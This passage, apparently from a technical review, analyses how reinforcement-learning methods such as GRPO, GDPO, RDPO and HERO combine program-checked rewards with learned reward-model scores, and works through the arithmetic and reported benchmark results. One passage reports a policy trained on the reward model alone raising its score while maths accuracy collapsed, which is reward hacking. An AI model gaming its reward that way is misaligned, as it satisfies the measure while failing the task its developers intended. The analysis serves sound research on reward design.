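| D | 0 | 0.2 | −0.80 | −0.56 | −1.36 |

The update makes B more likely despite its poor learned score, and C less likely despite its good one. Many developers would want this result, but it comes from the spread of the scores rather than the weights they chose. The two rewards would have equal influence if the learned score had a weight of 1.64. At any weight above 2, the failing response C would have a higher total reward than the passing response B.

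If all four rollouts pass, the check adds 1 to every total, and GRPO removes that 1 when it subtracts the mean. The learned score then determines all the advantages, which become +1.15 for A, −0.82 for B, +0.82 for C and −1.15 for D. Its weight no longer matters, even if it is only 0.01, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels it. The same happens when all four fail, so the update then favours whichever wrong answer the reward model scores highest.

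A developer might add a learned score with a tiny weight, intending it only to break ties. But when every answer in a group gets the same tool-checked reward, the learned score determines the whole update. Such groups made up more than half of the maths run that Yu and colleagues logged.

This may help explain why the Tulu 3 developers got worse results on grade-school maths when they added reward-model scores to the check. Tulu 3 trained with PPO, so the group arithmetic doesn't apply exactly. Still, under either algorithm, when all the responses to a prompt pass the check, their rewards differ only in the learned score. This will happen often with a model that already solves most grade-school problems. The ablation compared final results and didn't test this explanation.

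### The balance shifts from prompt to prompt

Each weight stays fixed for the whole run, but the deviations differ between prompts and change as the policy learns. The next table shows the ratio of a check's influence to a learned score's, with both weights set to 1 and eight rollouts per group.

| Rollouts that pass | Deviation of the check | Ratio if learned scores vary by 0.304 | Ratio if they vary by 0.05 |
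|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | 0.33 | 1.1 | 6.6 |
| 2 of 8 | 0.43 | 1.4 | 8.7 |
| 4 of 8 | 0.50 | 1.6 | 10 |
| 7 of 8 | 0.33 | 1.1 | 6.6 |
| 8 of 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column describes a common situation, in which developers rescale reward-model scores to the range from 0 to 1 to match the check. Suppose the raw scores can run from −10 to 10, but eight answers to one prompt typically differ by about one point. After rescaling, the deviation within the group is 0.05. On prompts where the check results differ among the rollouts, the check then has up to ten times the influence of the reward model, so the policy would learn almost entirely from the check. On the other prompts, the check has no influence and the policy would learn only from the reward model.

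Pan and colleagues simulated groups of eight with four reward components and increased the spread of one component. It dominated the advantage once its standard deviation was roughly three times that of the others. In *Two is better than one*, Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematical reasoning by adding two signals taken from the model itself, how often its sampled answers agree and how confident it is in its tokens. Confidence contributed roughly ten times as much to the gradient as agreement did. Neither signal is a check or a preference score, but the same arithmetic applies when those two rewards are added.

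*SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) offers a further hint from a tool-calling experiment. The reward for calling the right tool with the right parameters ranged from −3 to 3, while the reward for correct formatting was 0 or 1. With equal weights under GRPO, the correctness reward rose immediately and levelled off around step 25 to 30. The format reward stayed near zero until correctness had almost stopped rising. The formula predicts this pattern when one reward has a much wider range, but correctness may also have been easier to learn.

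A learned score doesn't always vary more often than a check, because any reward on a coarse scale can give every output in a group the same score, whether a program or a model produces it. Pan and colleagues trained one version of their slide model on scores from 0 to 5 that GPT-5-mini gave to the rendered slides. In about 30% of groups, all eight slides got the same score, so the model learned nothing from those groups. With programs that measured whitespace, overlaps and similar faults on continuous scales, this happened in 0.14% of groups.

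### GDPO: standardize first, then add

If the trouble comes from adding the rewards before standardizing them, the obvious fix is to standardize each reward first and then add them. *GDPO* (Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization; Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) does this.

1. For each reward separately, subtract the group mean and divide by the group's standard deviation.
2. Multiply each result by its weight and add them up.
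3. Standardize these sums once more across the whole batch, so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger.

Leaving out the last step, the advantage is simply

$$A_i=w_c\,z_{c,i}+w_s\,z_{s,i}$$

In the example with four rollouts, GDPO with equal weights gives A +2.15, B +0.18, C −0.18 and D −2.15. The check and the learned score count equally, so B, which passes but has poor prose, is only just ahead of C, which fails but has good prose. Whether that is an improvement depends on the task. For a maths answer, most people would prefer the GRPO result, and to get it with GDPO they would have to give the check a larger weight.

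Liu and colleagues motivate GDPO with a smaller case of two rollouts and two pass/fail rewards, so each rollout's total is 0, 1 or 2. If the totals are 0 and 1, GRPO assigns advantages of −0.71 and +0.71. (The formula used so far would give −1 and +1, but Liu and colleagues calculate the standard deviation with *n* − 1.) If the totals are 0 and 2, GRPO assigns the same advantages, although the better rollout now satisfies both requirements. GDPO gives −0.71 and +0.71 in the first case and −1.41 and +1.41 in the second.

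GDPO can't recover every lost distinction. Liu and colleagues also describe three rollouts in which the first two satisfy only one requirement and the third satisfies only the other. All the totals are 1, so GRPO provides no learning signal, and they write that GDPO would produce non-zero advantages. Each reward's advantages are non-zero on their own, but the two rewards are exact opposites here, so with equal weights their advantages cancel for every rollout.

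When every rollout passes, the check still contributes nothing under GDPO, and the learned score still determines the ranking. But the resulting update is smaller than for a mixed group, whereas GRPO would weight the two groups equally. Before the batch step, the advantages in the all-pass version of the example have a standard deviation of 1, compared with 1.53 in the mixed version, and the batch step divides both by the same number.

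### What GDPO achieved in tests

For the tool-calling experiment, Liu and colleagues trained small Qwen2.5 models for 100 steps on 4,000 examples, with four rollouts per question. They used the same two rewards as He and colleagues, a correctness reward from −3 to 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. The scores are averages over five runs on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, a benchmark for calling software tools.

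| Model and method | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, before training | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| 1.5B, GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| 1.5B, GRPO without dividing by the deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
| 1.5B, GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |
| 3B, before training | 31.9% | 58.4% |
| 3B, GRPO | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| 3B, GDPO | 40.9% | 82.2% |

GDPO gains two or three points of accuracy. The 0% result is more surprising. Removing the division by the standard deviation doesn't change the balance between the two rewards within a group, since both were divided by the same number, but it does change how groups compare with each other. The standard deviation is at most 0.5 in a group where only the format varies, but can reach 3 where correctness varies, so the training signal for format may have been too weak to learn from.

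On maths, the second reward was for keeping the response within 4,000 tokens. A 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 29.8% on AIME before training, 29.4% after training with GDPO, and 23.1% after training with GRPO. GDPO kept accuracy nearly unchanged while reducing the share of responses over the limit from 91.5% to 6.5%.

Programs computed every reward in these experiments by checking tool matching, formatting, answers, length, unit tests and crashes. The paper is good evidence that GRPO loses distinctions between rewards when they are added together, but none of its experiments add a learned preference score to a program-checked reward.

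The maths experiments also show that accurate weights don't guarantee the intended priorities. Liu and colleagues kept the weight on correctness at 1 and lowered the weight on length. Reducing the length weight to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME responses by at most 1.3 percentage points under either method. The share clearly rose only at 0.25. They attribute this to length being the easier goal, since a policy can learn to write less much faster than it can learn to solve more problems. In an earlier run, the policy had almost perfected length within about 100 steps.

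The arithmetic suggests another reason in GDPO's case. If one response in a group of 16 is too long, its standardized length score is −3.87. Halving the weight still leaves −1.94, which is a strong push against a rare mistake. (Liu and colleagues had more success when they rewarded brevity only in correct answers, which is a form of gating.)

### RDPO: ranks, gaps and correlations

Bai and colleagues work at Meituan, a Chinese technology company, and developed their method, Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization (RDPO), for its LongCat-Flash model. Their experiments do mix checked and learned rewards. One training run covers four kinds of task, each with its own set:

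| Task | Rewards added together |
|---|---|
| Maths | Answer check, length |
| Code | Code check, usually by running the program, and length |
| Instructions | Constraint check, rubric score |
| Writing | Reward-model score, rubric score, length |

A generative reward model marks each rubric item as met or not met, so the reward on instruction prompts combines a program's check with a learned model's score. On writing prompts, a program measures only length. RDPO also limits the reward-model score when the rubric score is low.

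Two complaints about GDPO led to the design. The first concerns lopsided groups. If seven of eight rollouts pass a check, as in the word-limit example, half of the group's total advantage rests on the lone failure. An outlying reward-model score has a similar effect. RDPO therefore replaces standardizing with what Bai and colleagues call magnitude-aware quantile normalization:

1. Sort the group's scores for one reward from lowest to highest.
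2. Measure the gap between each pair of neighbours, divide it by a typical spread for that reward across the batch, and take the logarithm of one plus the result.
3. Place the rollouts along a scale from 0 to 1, spaced in proportion to these compressed gaps.
4. Convert the positions into values on a bell curve.

A pure ranking would treat all gaps as equal, and standardizing preserves their relative sizes. Compressing the gaps with a logarithm falls between the two. If most gaps in a group equal the typical spread and one is 47 times as wide, the wide gap is only about 5.6 times as wide as the others after compression. A pass/fail check produces only one gap, between the failures and the passes, so a lone failure should end up about as far from the middle as the passes.

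The other complaint is that rewards overlap. If a rubric score and a reward-model score both rise with good organization, adding them counts organization twice. RDPO estimates the correlations during training and applies a transformation called whitening, which turns correlated signals into uncorrelated ones with equal variance before adding them:

$$A_i=\mathbf{1}^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1/2}\,\mathbf{a}_i$$

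Here $\mathbf{a}_i$ lists the normalized rewards of rollout *i*, $\Sigma$ is their estimated covariance matrix, and the row of ones adds up the result.

For a task with two rewards, this does less than it seems to. If the rewards have equal variance and a correlation of $\rho$, the formula reduces to

$$A_i=\frac{a_{1,i}+a_{2,i}}{\sqrt{1+\rho}}$$

When two rewards have equal variance, whitening them before adding them gives the ordinary sum multiplied by a constant. This doesn't change which rollout scores higher on a prompt or the relative weight of the two rewards. It only changes the task's weight in the batch, by a factor of 0.79 if the rewards have a correlation of 0.6 and 1.58 if the correlation is −0.6. Three of the four tasks have just two rewards, so whitening probably acts mainly as a task weight there, although the normalized variances won't be exactly equal. With three rewards,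 whitening can change their relative weights. If the reward-model and rubric scores for a piece of writing had a correlation of 0.6 and neither was correlated with length, those two scores would each have a weight of 0.79 and length would have a weight of 1.

### RDPO's results and the creative-writing reversal

Bai and colleagues first tried the method on a smaller model from the LongCat-Flash family and then on LongCat-Flash itself. As in the Nemotron-Cascade results, a program scores IFEval and a model judge scores Arena-Hard.

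| Model | Benchmark | Before training | GRPO | GDPO | RDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | IFEval | 72.6 | 76.5 | 78.6 | 83.6 |
| Smaller | Arena-Hard, hard prompts | 12.9 | 13.3 | 14.0 | 14.4 |
| Smaller | Arena-Hard, creative writing | 30.1 | 26.1 | 24.0 | 21.5 |
| LongCat-Flash | IFEval | 86.1 | 89.5 | not reported | 90.4 |
| LongCat-Flash | Arena-Hard, hard prompts | 49.4 | 65.8 | not reported | 76.1 |
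| LongCat-Flash | Arena-Hard, creative writing | 70.6 | 82.5 | not reported | 89.0 |
| LongCat-Flash | WritingBench | 83.2 | 84.1 | not reported | 87.6 |
| LongCat-Flash | GuideBench (following guidelines) | 87.8 | 84.4 | not reported | 87.0 |
| LongCat-Flash | HumanEval+ (programming) | 92.7 | 89.0 | not reported | 91.5 |

In the large run, RDPO beats GRPO by 6.5 points on creative writing and by 10.3 on hard prompts, but the two score almost the same on IFEval. RDPO also recovers most of what GRPO lost on GuideBench and HumanEval+. These are the best published results for a weighted sum that includes both kinds of reward, and they come from the developer's own report. They don't include GDPO, so they can't show whether ranks and whitening improve on that simpler repair.

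In the small run, the more a method raised the IFEval score, the more it lowered the creative writing score. RDPO had the best score on constraints and the worst on creative writing, 8.6 points below the starting model. Bai and colleagues call the small-scale results encouraging and list six benchmarks on which RDPO beat GDPO, but the list doesn't include creative writing, and they don't discuss the drop.

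The tests of RDPO's separate parts don't fit the explanation that it simply trades writing quality for instruction following. Quantile normalization alone scored 81.7 on IFEval and 27.5 on creative writing, and whitening alone scored 81.3 and 25.2. Both variants beat GDPO on both measures, and only the combination fell below it on creative writing. Bai and colleagues give no error estimates, so some of these differences may be noise.

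Ordinary GRPO lowered the small model's creative writing score by 4 points and raised the large model's by 11.9, so the direction of the change depended on something other than how the rewards were added. The larger model may have been able to satisfy constraints without making its prose worse, or the two runs may have differed in data or length.

### Weights that change during training

Putting all rewards on the same scale can amplify noise. He and colleagues point out that once the policy has nearly mastered one reward, the remaining variation in that reward is mostly noise, and GDPO scales it up to match the variation in a reward the policy can still learn from. In their illustration, fluctuations of 0.05 in a nearly perfect reward become standardized values of about 1.4, large enough to reverse the order of the two best rollouts.

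Their method, Stage-Aware Dynamic Weighting (SAW), recalculates the weights at every step from each reward's coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean, over the whole batch. For a pass/fail check this is

$$\frac{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p}=\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}$$

which is 3 when 10% of responses pass, 1 when half pass and 0.33 when 90% pass. SAW therefore shifts weight towards checks that the policy seldom passes and away from those it has almost mastered.

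The gains were small. On tool calling, SAW raised the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 32.6% to 33.5% with GRPO and from 33.8% to 34.0% with GDPO. On summaries of Reddit posts, where a model judge scored quality and conciseness out of 10 each, the total rose from 18.2 to 18.8 with GRPO and from 18.8 to 19.1 with GDPO. The same judge supplied the training rewards, so part of the gain may be specific to that judge. SAW added less than 3% to training time. Both rewards came from programs in the tool-calling experiment and from the judge in the summary experiment, so again neither experiment combined a tool-checked reward with a learned one.

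That combination would cause problems for SAW, because it divides by the mean and Bradley–Terry scores have no natural zero. The learned scores in the four-rollout example have a coefficient of variation of 0.55, and adding 5 to each score would cut it to 0.05. He et al. acknowledge the problem and suggest rescaling by the lowest score in the batch, but they didn't test this fix.

### Combining gradients instead of scores

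A learned score and a check may also differ in how strongly they affect the model's parameters. *ORPG* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) calculates a separate gradient for each reward and then merges the gradients. Each gradient is the direction in which the parameters would move if that reward were the only one.

If the two gradients broadly agree, ORPG reduces the influence of the longer one. For example, if one is nine times as long as the other, their contributions to an ordinary sum are in a ratio of 9 to 1. ORPG moves this ratio towards its square root, 3 to 1, and moves it further the more closely the gradients' directions agree. If the gradients conflict, ORPG removes from each the component that opposes the other. When one reward has priority, ORPG leaves that reward's gradient intact and removes the opposing component only from the other.

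A 4-billion-parameter model trained with the method averaged 5.59 on helpfulness and 6.90 on safety, both learned rewards, compared with 5.17 and 6.44 for GDPO. Most of the gain came from rebalancing gradients that already agreed. The gradients rarely conflicted outright, and the method had to trim them in only 6.5% of updates.

On maths problems with a length limit, where both rewards were programmatic, ORPG averaged 66.7% accuracy, about a point above the starting model, with responses 19% shorter. GRPO and GDPO cut length much more but lost about five or six points of accuracy. Fang and colleagues also gave length advantages only to correct answers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the gradient method. Each reward needs its own backward pass through the network, which is the most compute-intensive part of an update. In timings by He and colleagues, a different method that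 also compares gradients took more than two and a half times as long per step as GRPO.

### Avoiding the sum altogether

Any weighted sum of the two rewards fixes a tradeoff between them, such as how much better the prose must be to make up for a failed check. *Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) introduces POLPO, a method that avoids fixing one. POLPO treats one response as better than another only if it passes every check the other passes and at least one more. If each response passes a check the other fails, POLPO leaves the pair unordered. Training then raises the probability that the policy's ranking of the responses agrees with every pair that was ordered.

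The same rule would order five of the six pairs in the four-rollout example. A ranks above the other three, and B and C both rank above D. The rule would not order B and C, the only pair whose order depends on the weights.

Training on a sum of rewards can produce a policy that scores well overall but almost always fails one check. In a toy experiment, the task was to fill in a short program that prints one word for multiples of 3, another for multiples of 11 and a third for multiples of both. Each input from 1 to 60 had its own check, and 33 was the only input that is a multiple of both. After 153,600 sampled programs, a policy trained with GRPO on the share of checks passed satisfied 98% of them on average, but had a 0.03% chance of getting 33 right. With POLPO, that chance was 99.3%.

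On real tasks the gains were smaller. A 0.6-billion-parameter model trained with POLPO wrote programs that passed every test for 44.7% of problems in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, compared with 42.5% when trained with GRPO using the share of tests passed as the reward. On prompts with up to five constraints, a 4-billion-parameter model satisfied all of them 61.3% of the time with POLPO and 57.1% with GRPO.

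The experiments use only pass/fail checks. The rule could formally take a learned score too, but among responses with the same check result, it would treat 0.51 against 0.50 the same as 0.9 against 0.2, so small differences caused by noise in the reward model would count as clear wins. If no response in a group beats another under this rule, the model learns nothing from that group, which Yamashita and colleagues name as the method's main limitation.

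### GDPO against GRPO in other papers

Several of these papers used GDPO as a component or compared against it, so their results partly test the original claim that GDPO consistently outperforms GRPO.

| Experiment | Measure | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, 1.5B | Tool-calling accuracy | 30.2% | 32.8% |
| Liu and colleagues, 3B | Tool-calling accuracy | 39.2% | 40.9% |
| He and colleagues, 1.5B | Tool-calling accuracy | 32.6% | 33.8% |
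| He and colleagues, 3B | Tool-calling accuracy | 36.3% | 35.6% |
| Pan and colleagues, 30B | Human rating of slides | 3.44 | 3.56 |
| Fang and colleagues, 4B | Maths accuracy with a length reward | 60.7% | 59.3% |
| Yamashita and colleagues, 0.6B | Programs passing every test | 42.5% | 36.5% |
| Yamashita and colleagues, 4B | Programs passing every test | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| Bai and colleagues, smaller model | IFEval | 76.5 | 78.6 |
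| Bai and colleagues, smaller model | Creative writing | 26.1 | 24.0 |

GDPO's advantage is inconsistent. People who propose a competing method have less reason to tune GDPO carefully, which may account for some of its losses. But the method itself may plausibly have caused the 6-point loss on programs. Yamashita and colleagues treated each unit test as a separate reward, and standardizing gives a test that one rollout in eight fails as much total influence as a test that half of them fail. Equal influence helps when an important reward has little effect only because of its scale. With several tests of the same program, the differences in spread that standardizing removes may have carried useful information.

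## How can a check gate or bound the learned score?

A weighted sum lets good prose make up for a failed check. In the four-rollout example, the failing response C overtakes the passing response B once the learned score has a weight above 2. Gating prevents this because the check result determines whether the learned score counts, or how far it can move the total.

The simplest version is a hard gate. Write $c$ for the check result and $s$ for the learned score of one response:

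$$R=\begin{cases}s & \text{if } c=1\\ 0 & \text{if } c=0.\end{cases}$$

This goes wrong with raw reward-model scores. They have no natural zero, so a passing response with a score of −2 would end up below every failing one. Rescaling the scores to the range from 0 to 1 and adding a reward for the pass itself fixes the problem:

$$R=c+w\,c\,s$$

A bounded bonus also counts the learned scores of failing responses, but keeps them too small to outweigh the check:

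$$R=c+\lambda s,\qquad 0\le s\le 1,\quad 0<\lambda<1$$

A failing response gets at most $\lambda$, and a passing response gets at least 1. Banding produces a similar separation by rescaling each group's learned scores to fill a separate interval.

Truncation suits checks that give partial credit. If the check's value is below a threshold $t$, the learned score can't exceed it:

$$s'=\begin{cases}\min(c,s) & \text{if } c<t\\ s & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

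With a pass/fail check, a failing response has $c=0$, so its learned score becomes 0 and truncation turns into a hard gate.

Applied to the four rollouts, the designs give these results:

| Design | Rewards for A, B, C, D | GRPO advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Check alone | 1, 1, 0, 0 | +1.00, +1.00, −1.00, −1.00 |
| Weighted sum, equal weights | 1.9, 1.3, 0.8, 0.2 | +1.36, +0.40, −0.40, −1.36 |
| Hard gate | 0.9, 0.3, 0, 0 | +1.63, 0.00, −0.82, −0.82 |
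| Hard gate plus a reward for passing (*w* = 1) | 1.9, 1.3, 0, 0 | +1.33, +0.60, −0.97, −0.97 |
| Bounded bonus (*λ* = 0.2) | 1.18, 1.06, 0.16, 0.04 | +1.11, +0.88, −0.88, −1.11 |
| Bands of ±0.1 | 1.1, 0.9, 0.1, −0.1 | +1.18, +0.78, −0.78, −1.18 |

Although B passed, training under the plain hard gate makes it neither more nor less likely, because its score of 0.3 equals the group mean. If A had scored any higher, training would have made B less likely.

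*Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes an early use of this idea. The reward always scored correct answers above incorrect ones, and a reward model ranked the answers within each set. One way to get this ordering is to add the check result (1 for a pass, 0 for a failure) to the sigmoid of the learned score, which puts passing answers between 1 and 2 and failing ones between 0 and 1. The team had trained the reward model on about 618,000 maths problems with six responses each, labelled by whether the final answer was correct, so its score was more a graded estimate of correctness than a judgement of style. They also kept only problems on which the language model got between two and five of eight attempts right. Most groups of sampled answers would therefore have contained both passes and failures, and the reward model would rarely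 have determined an update on its own.

### HERO's bands

Tao and colleagues presented HERO at the ICLR conference in 2026. It computes the reward as follows.

1. Run the check on every rollout in the group, and separate the passes from the failures.
2. Within each set, rescale the learned scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1.
3. Stretch the failures over a band around 0, and the passes over a band around 1.
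4. Multiply all the rewards in the group by a weight that depends on the prompt.

The first three steps amount to

$$R_i=\begin{cases}-\alpha+2\alpha\,u_i & \text{if } c_i=0\\ (1-\beta)+2\beta\,u_i & \text{if } c_i=1\end{cases}\qquad u_i=\frac{s_i-\min s}{\max s-\min s+\epsilon}$$

where the minimum and maximum cover only the rollouts with the same check result, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With $\alpha$ and $\beta$ both at 0.1, the four rollouts get 1.1, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.1. The bands stay apart as long as $\alpha+\beta$ is less than 1. The definition allows each to be as high as 1, at which point a failing response could beat a passing one, but the experiments used much smaller values.

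The rescaling discards the size of the differences between learned scores. If A and B had scored 0.90 and 0.89, they would still get 1.1 and 0.9. When responses are about equally good, noise in the reward model can therefore spread their rewards across the whole band.

A rollout that is alone in its band has the minimum score there, so it always gets the bottom of the band. The only correct answer in a group therefore gets 0.9 however well it is written. In a group of eight with one pass, and seven failures spaced evenly over their band, the pass has an advantage of +2.59, only slightly lower than the +2.65 it gets from the check alone. The failures change more, from −0.38 each with the check alone to a range from −0.04 for the best to −0.70 for the worst.

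### What HERO achieved

Tao and colleagues started their main experiment from Qwen3-4B-Base, after briefly fine-tuning it on its own correct answers. They took training problems from the OpenMathReasoning collection and sampled solutions. They classed problems as easy to verify if the sampled answers passed a rule-based checker, and as hard to verify if the answers failed. Each training set had 2,000 problems, and the mixed set drew half from each kind.

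A program scored the four easy-to-verify tests. GPT-4o scored the two hard-to-verify ones by comparing each answer with a reference.

| Training problems | Reward | Easy-to-verify tests | Hard-to-verify tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Model before reinforcement learning | 48.2 | 47.1 |
| Easy to verify | Reward model alone | 56.4 | 54.6 |
| Easy to verify | Check alone | 58.3 | 57.1 |
| Easy to verify | HERO | 62.0 | 66.3 |
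| Hard to verify | Reward model alone | 55.1 | 53.7 |
| Hard to verify | Check alone | 47.4 | 54.2 |
| Hard to verify | HERO | 56.8 | 56.5 |
| Mixed | Reward model alone | 55.1 | 54.0 |
| Mixed | Check alone | 56.1 | 58.9 |
| Mixed | HERO | 58.8 | 64.1 |

(The paper's discussion gives 47.4 as the check's result on the hard-to-verify tests. Its table has 54.2 there, and 47.4 on the easy ones.)

HERO has the best average in every setting, but its lead varies a lot. On hard-to-verify training problems, it beats the reward model alone by only 1.7 and 2.8 points. The formula predicts a small gap here because a check that rejects almost everything leaves nearly all rollouts in the failing band, where only the reward model separates them.

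HERO's largest lead over the better of the two single rewards, 9.2 points, comes from training on easy problems and testing on hard ones. On HardVerify-Math, one of the two hard tests, HERO scored 73.2, compared with 61.0 for training with the check alone. The test has 250 problems, so HERO solved about 30 more, with a single attempt at each. On the easy tests, more than half of the 3.7-point gain comes from one competition set, AMC, where the score rose from 61.3 to 69.4. The results include no estimate of how much they would vary if the training were repeated.

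HERO again had the best average in all six comparisons on a second model, the 8-billion-parameter OctoThinker, which started much lower. It beat the better of the two single rewards by 2.0 to 5.6 points. The one exception among the individual tests was HardVerify-Math after training on easy problems, where OctoThinker scored 28.4 with HERO and 31.6 with the check alone.

### Which parts of HERO matter?

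Tao and colleagues tested variations of the design on the Qwen model, trained on the easy-to-verify problems. In these ablations, the full method scored 62.0 on the easy-to-verify benchmarks and 73.2 on HardVerify-Math, the only hard-to-verify benchmark counted.

| Reward | Easy-to-verify tests | HardVerify-Math |
|---|---|---|
| Check alone | 58.3 | 61.0 |
| Weighted sum, weight 0.1 on the check | 57.6 | 60.2 |
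| Weighted sum, weight 0.5 on the check | 58.7 | 61.4 |
| Weighted sum, weight 0.9 on the check | 55.9 | 60.4 |
| Bands without prompt weights | 60.8 | 69.4 |
| Full HERO, 7B reward model | 62.0 | 73.2 |
| Full HERO, 72B reward model | 62.8 | 71.4 |

The weighted sums did no better than the check alone, but this may be an unfair test of weighting. If the sums used raw scores, the reward model could have had a large influence even with a weight of 0.1. Suppose its scores for one prompt have a standard deviation of 5. A weight of 0.1 reduces that to 0.5, while a pass/fail check with a weight of 0.9 has a standard deviation of at most 0.45. A sum that standardized each reward first would have been a stronger baseline.

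A reward model ten times as large made little difference, so a team that adopts bands can probably use a small one for maths.

HERO's most informative ablation graded only one side of the check at a time. When failing answers got graded scores and all passing answers got the same reward, the model reached 61.4 on the easy tests and 68.4 on HardVerify-Math. The comparison figures, 59.4 and 62.2, apparently come from grading only the passing answers. That arrangement is nearly the same as the hard gate with a reward for passing, and it gained barely a point over the check alone. Most of HERO's benefit in these experiments came from ranking wrong answers, which a hard gate never does.

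This result may not carry over to other tasks. A correct maths answer has little left to improve that a maths test would measure, but a summary can meet its word limit and still need improvement in most of what readers care about.

The best band width also depended on the problem set. Bands of ±0.05 worked best on the easy-to-verify set, while wider bands of ±0.1 or ±0.2 worked best on the mixed set, where the checker rejected more answers. The main results used ±0.05 for the easy-to-verify set and ±0.1 for the other two sets.

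To see how well the reward model ranks answers, Tao and colleagues also compared its scores with the check's results on all the mixed groups from one training step. Averaged over the groups, the reward model scored a randomly chosen correct response above a randomly chosen incorrect response to the same problem 79% of the time. The median was 92%, but in 13.7% of groups the reward model did about as well as guessing. So it ranks answers to the same problem considerably better than its error rates at a single threshold would suggest. However, the check already separates right from wrong in a mixed group. The bands depend on how well the reward model ranks wrong answers against each other, which this test doesn't measure.

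### Bounding the reward may not bound the update

When every rollout in a group gets the same verdict, GRPO's normalization cancels out the width of the band, just as it cancels out a small weight in a weighted sum. For example, if all four rollouts fail, HERO with bands of ±0.1 gives them rewards of 0.10, −0.07, 0.07 and −0.10, but GRPO then divides by the group's standard deviation, which is only 0.087.

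The reward model alone would have produced the same advantages, and using bands of ±0.001 would not change them. The best wrong answer in this group gets almost the same advantage (+1.15) as the best right answer in the mixed group (+1.18). A bounded bonus behaves the same way.

Without a check to restrain it, a reward model's score can rise while accuracy collapses. Tao and colleagues trained on the hard-to-verify problems with the reward model as the only reward, and its average score rose from below 5 to over 30 within 100 steps. Accuracy on MATH500, a standard maths test, fell from about 75% at step 50 to below 20% at step 100, and to almost nothing by step 150. The same reward model caused no collapse on the easy-to-verify problems. The results table lists 79.6% on MATH500 for training with the reward model on hard problems, presumably from a checkpoint saved before the collapse. HERO's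 80.0% on the same data therefore doesn't show that its bands would have prevented a collapse in a longer run.

Leaving out the division by each group's standard deviation restores the bound. In the all-fail group, the advantages would then be at most 0.1 in size, while A in the mixed group would get +0.6. Gulhane and Indurthi skip the division in HARMO for a related reason. Dividing by the whole batch's standard deviation instead would also keep small rewards small.

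The prompt weight in HERO's last step raises the same question. It depends on how much the raw learned scores vary within the group:

$$w=w_{\min}+\frac{w_{\max}-w_{\min}}{1+e^{-k(\sigma_s-\bar\sigma)}}$$

where $\sigma_s$ is the standard deviation of the group's learned scores and $\bar\sigma$ is a running average of that quantity. The experiments set the limits at 0.4 and 3.0, so a prompt with average variation has a weight of 1.7, and one on which the reward model sees large differences has a weight close to 3. But multiplying all the rewards in a group by 3 also multiplies their standard deviation by 3. If GRPO divides one by the other, the weight has no effect at all.

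The ablation nevertheless reports gains of 1.2 and 3.8 points from the weights. The published training settings don't show whether the division was on. If it was off, the bands did limit the updates and the weights may have helped. If it was on, the weights had no effect, and the 3.8-point gain shows how far two equivalent runs can differ. Several other differences in the ablation table are 3.8 points or smaller.

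### Should the harder reward be the gate?

Liu and colleagues provide the clearest comparison between gating and reweighting. Lowering the weight on their length reward had barely changed the model's behaviour, so they gave the reward only to responses that stayed within 4,000 tokens and had a correct answer.

| Response | Separate rewards | Length reward only if correct |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, within the limit | 2 | 2 |
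| Correct, too long | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong, within the limit | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong, too long | 0 | 0 |

When correctness and brevity have separate, equally weighted rewards, a short wrong answer scores as much as a long correct one. In a group where every answer is wrong, length alone determines the update, so the policy learns to give shorter wrong answers. Giving the brevity reward only to correct answers removes both effects.

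These are the results on AIME for a 7-billion-parameter model trained with GDPO:

| Length reward | Accuracy | Responses over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| Separate, weight 1 | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| Separate, weight 0.25 | 54.7% | 3.9% |
| Only if correct, weight 1 | 57.7% | 12.3% |
| Only if correct, weight 0.25 | 57.7% | 32.8% |

At equal weight, the gate raised accuracy by 4.6 points, enough for the trained model to beat the original, but 12.3% of responses ran over the length limit. Cutting the weight to a quarter without a gate recovered only 1.6 points. The weight also worked more as intended with the gate, since lowering it let through more long answers. Across five maths benchmarks, the gate raised average accuracy from 68.8% to 70.4%. It also raised ordinary GRPO's accuracy on AIME from 50.2% to 53.3%, but 29.2% of responses were then too long.

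The experiment is good evidence that a gate can enforce a priority that weights can't. But programs computed both rewards, so it doesn't test whether a gate protects a learned score or protects anything else from one.

Liu and colleagues recommend making the easier reward depend on the harder one, so the choice of gate varies by task. In maths, getting the right answer is the hard part, so the answer check makes sense as the gate. In a 300-word summary, quality is harder to achieve than the word limit, so the reward for staying under 300 words should count only when the learned score is high enough. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* uses a gate in roughly this direction, penalizing responses that passed the check but scored too low with the reward model. The drawback is that a reward model's mistakes can then override a correct result from the program.

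### Truncation in RDPO

Bai and colleagues use this mixed kind of gate in the reward for their RDPO runs on LongCat-Flash. On writing prompts, each response gets a rubric score and a reward-model score, both between 0 and 1. If the rubric score is below 0.5, the reward-model score can't exceed the rubric score. The cap is meant to stop general polish from hiding a failure to do what the prompt required.

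Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted items and the reward model gives a response 0.9. If the response meets four items, its two scores are 0.4 and 0.4, for a total of 0.8. If it meets five, they are 0.5 and 0.9, for a total of 1.4. The fifth item therefore adds 0.6, while each of the others adds 0.1 or 0.2. (These totals are before RDPO normalizes the scores.) Near the threshold, one wrong verdict on an item can change the reward more than several real improvements.

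A generative reward model produces the verdicts, so on these prompts one learned score limits another. Some rubric items are labeled "essential", and failing any of them sets the whole rubric score to zero. The cap then reduces the reward-model score to zero too.

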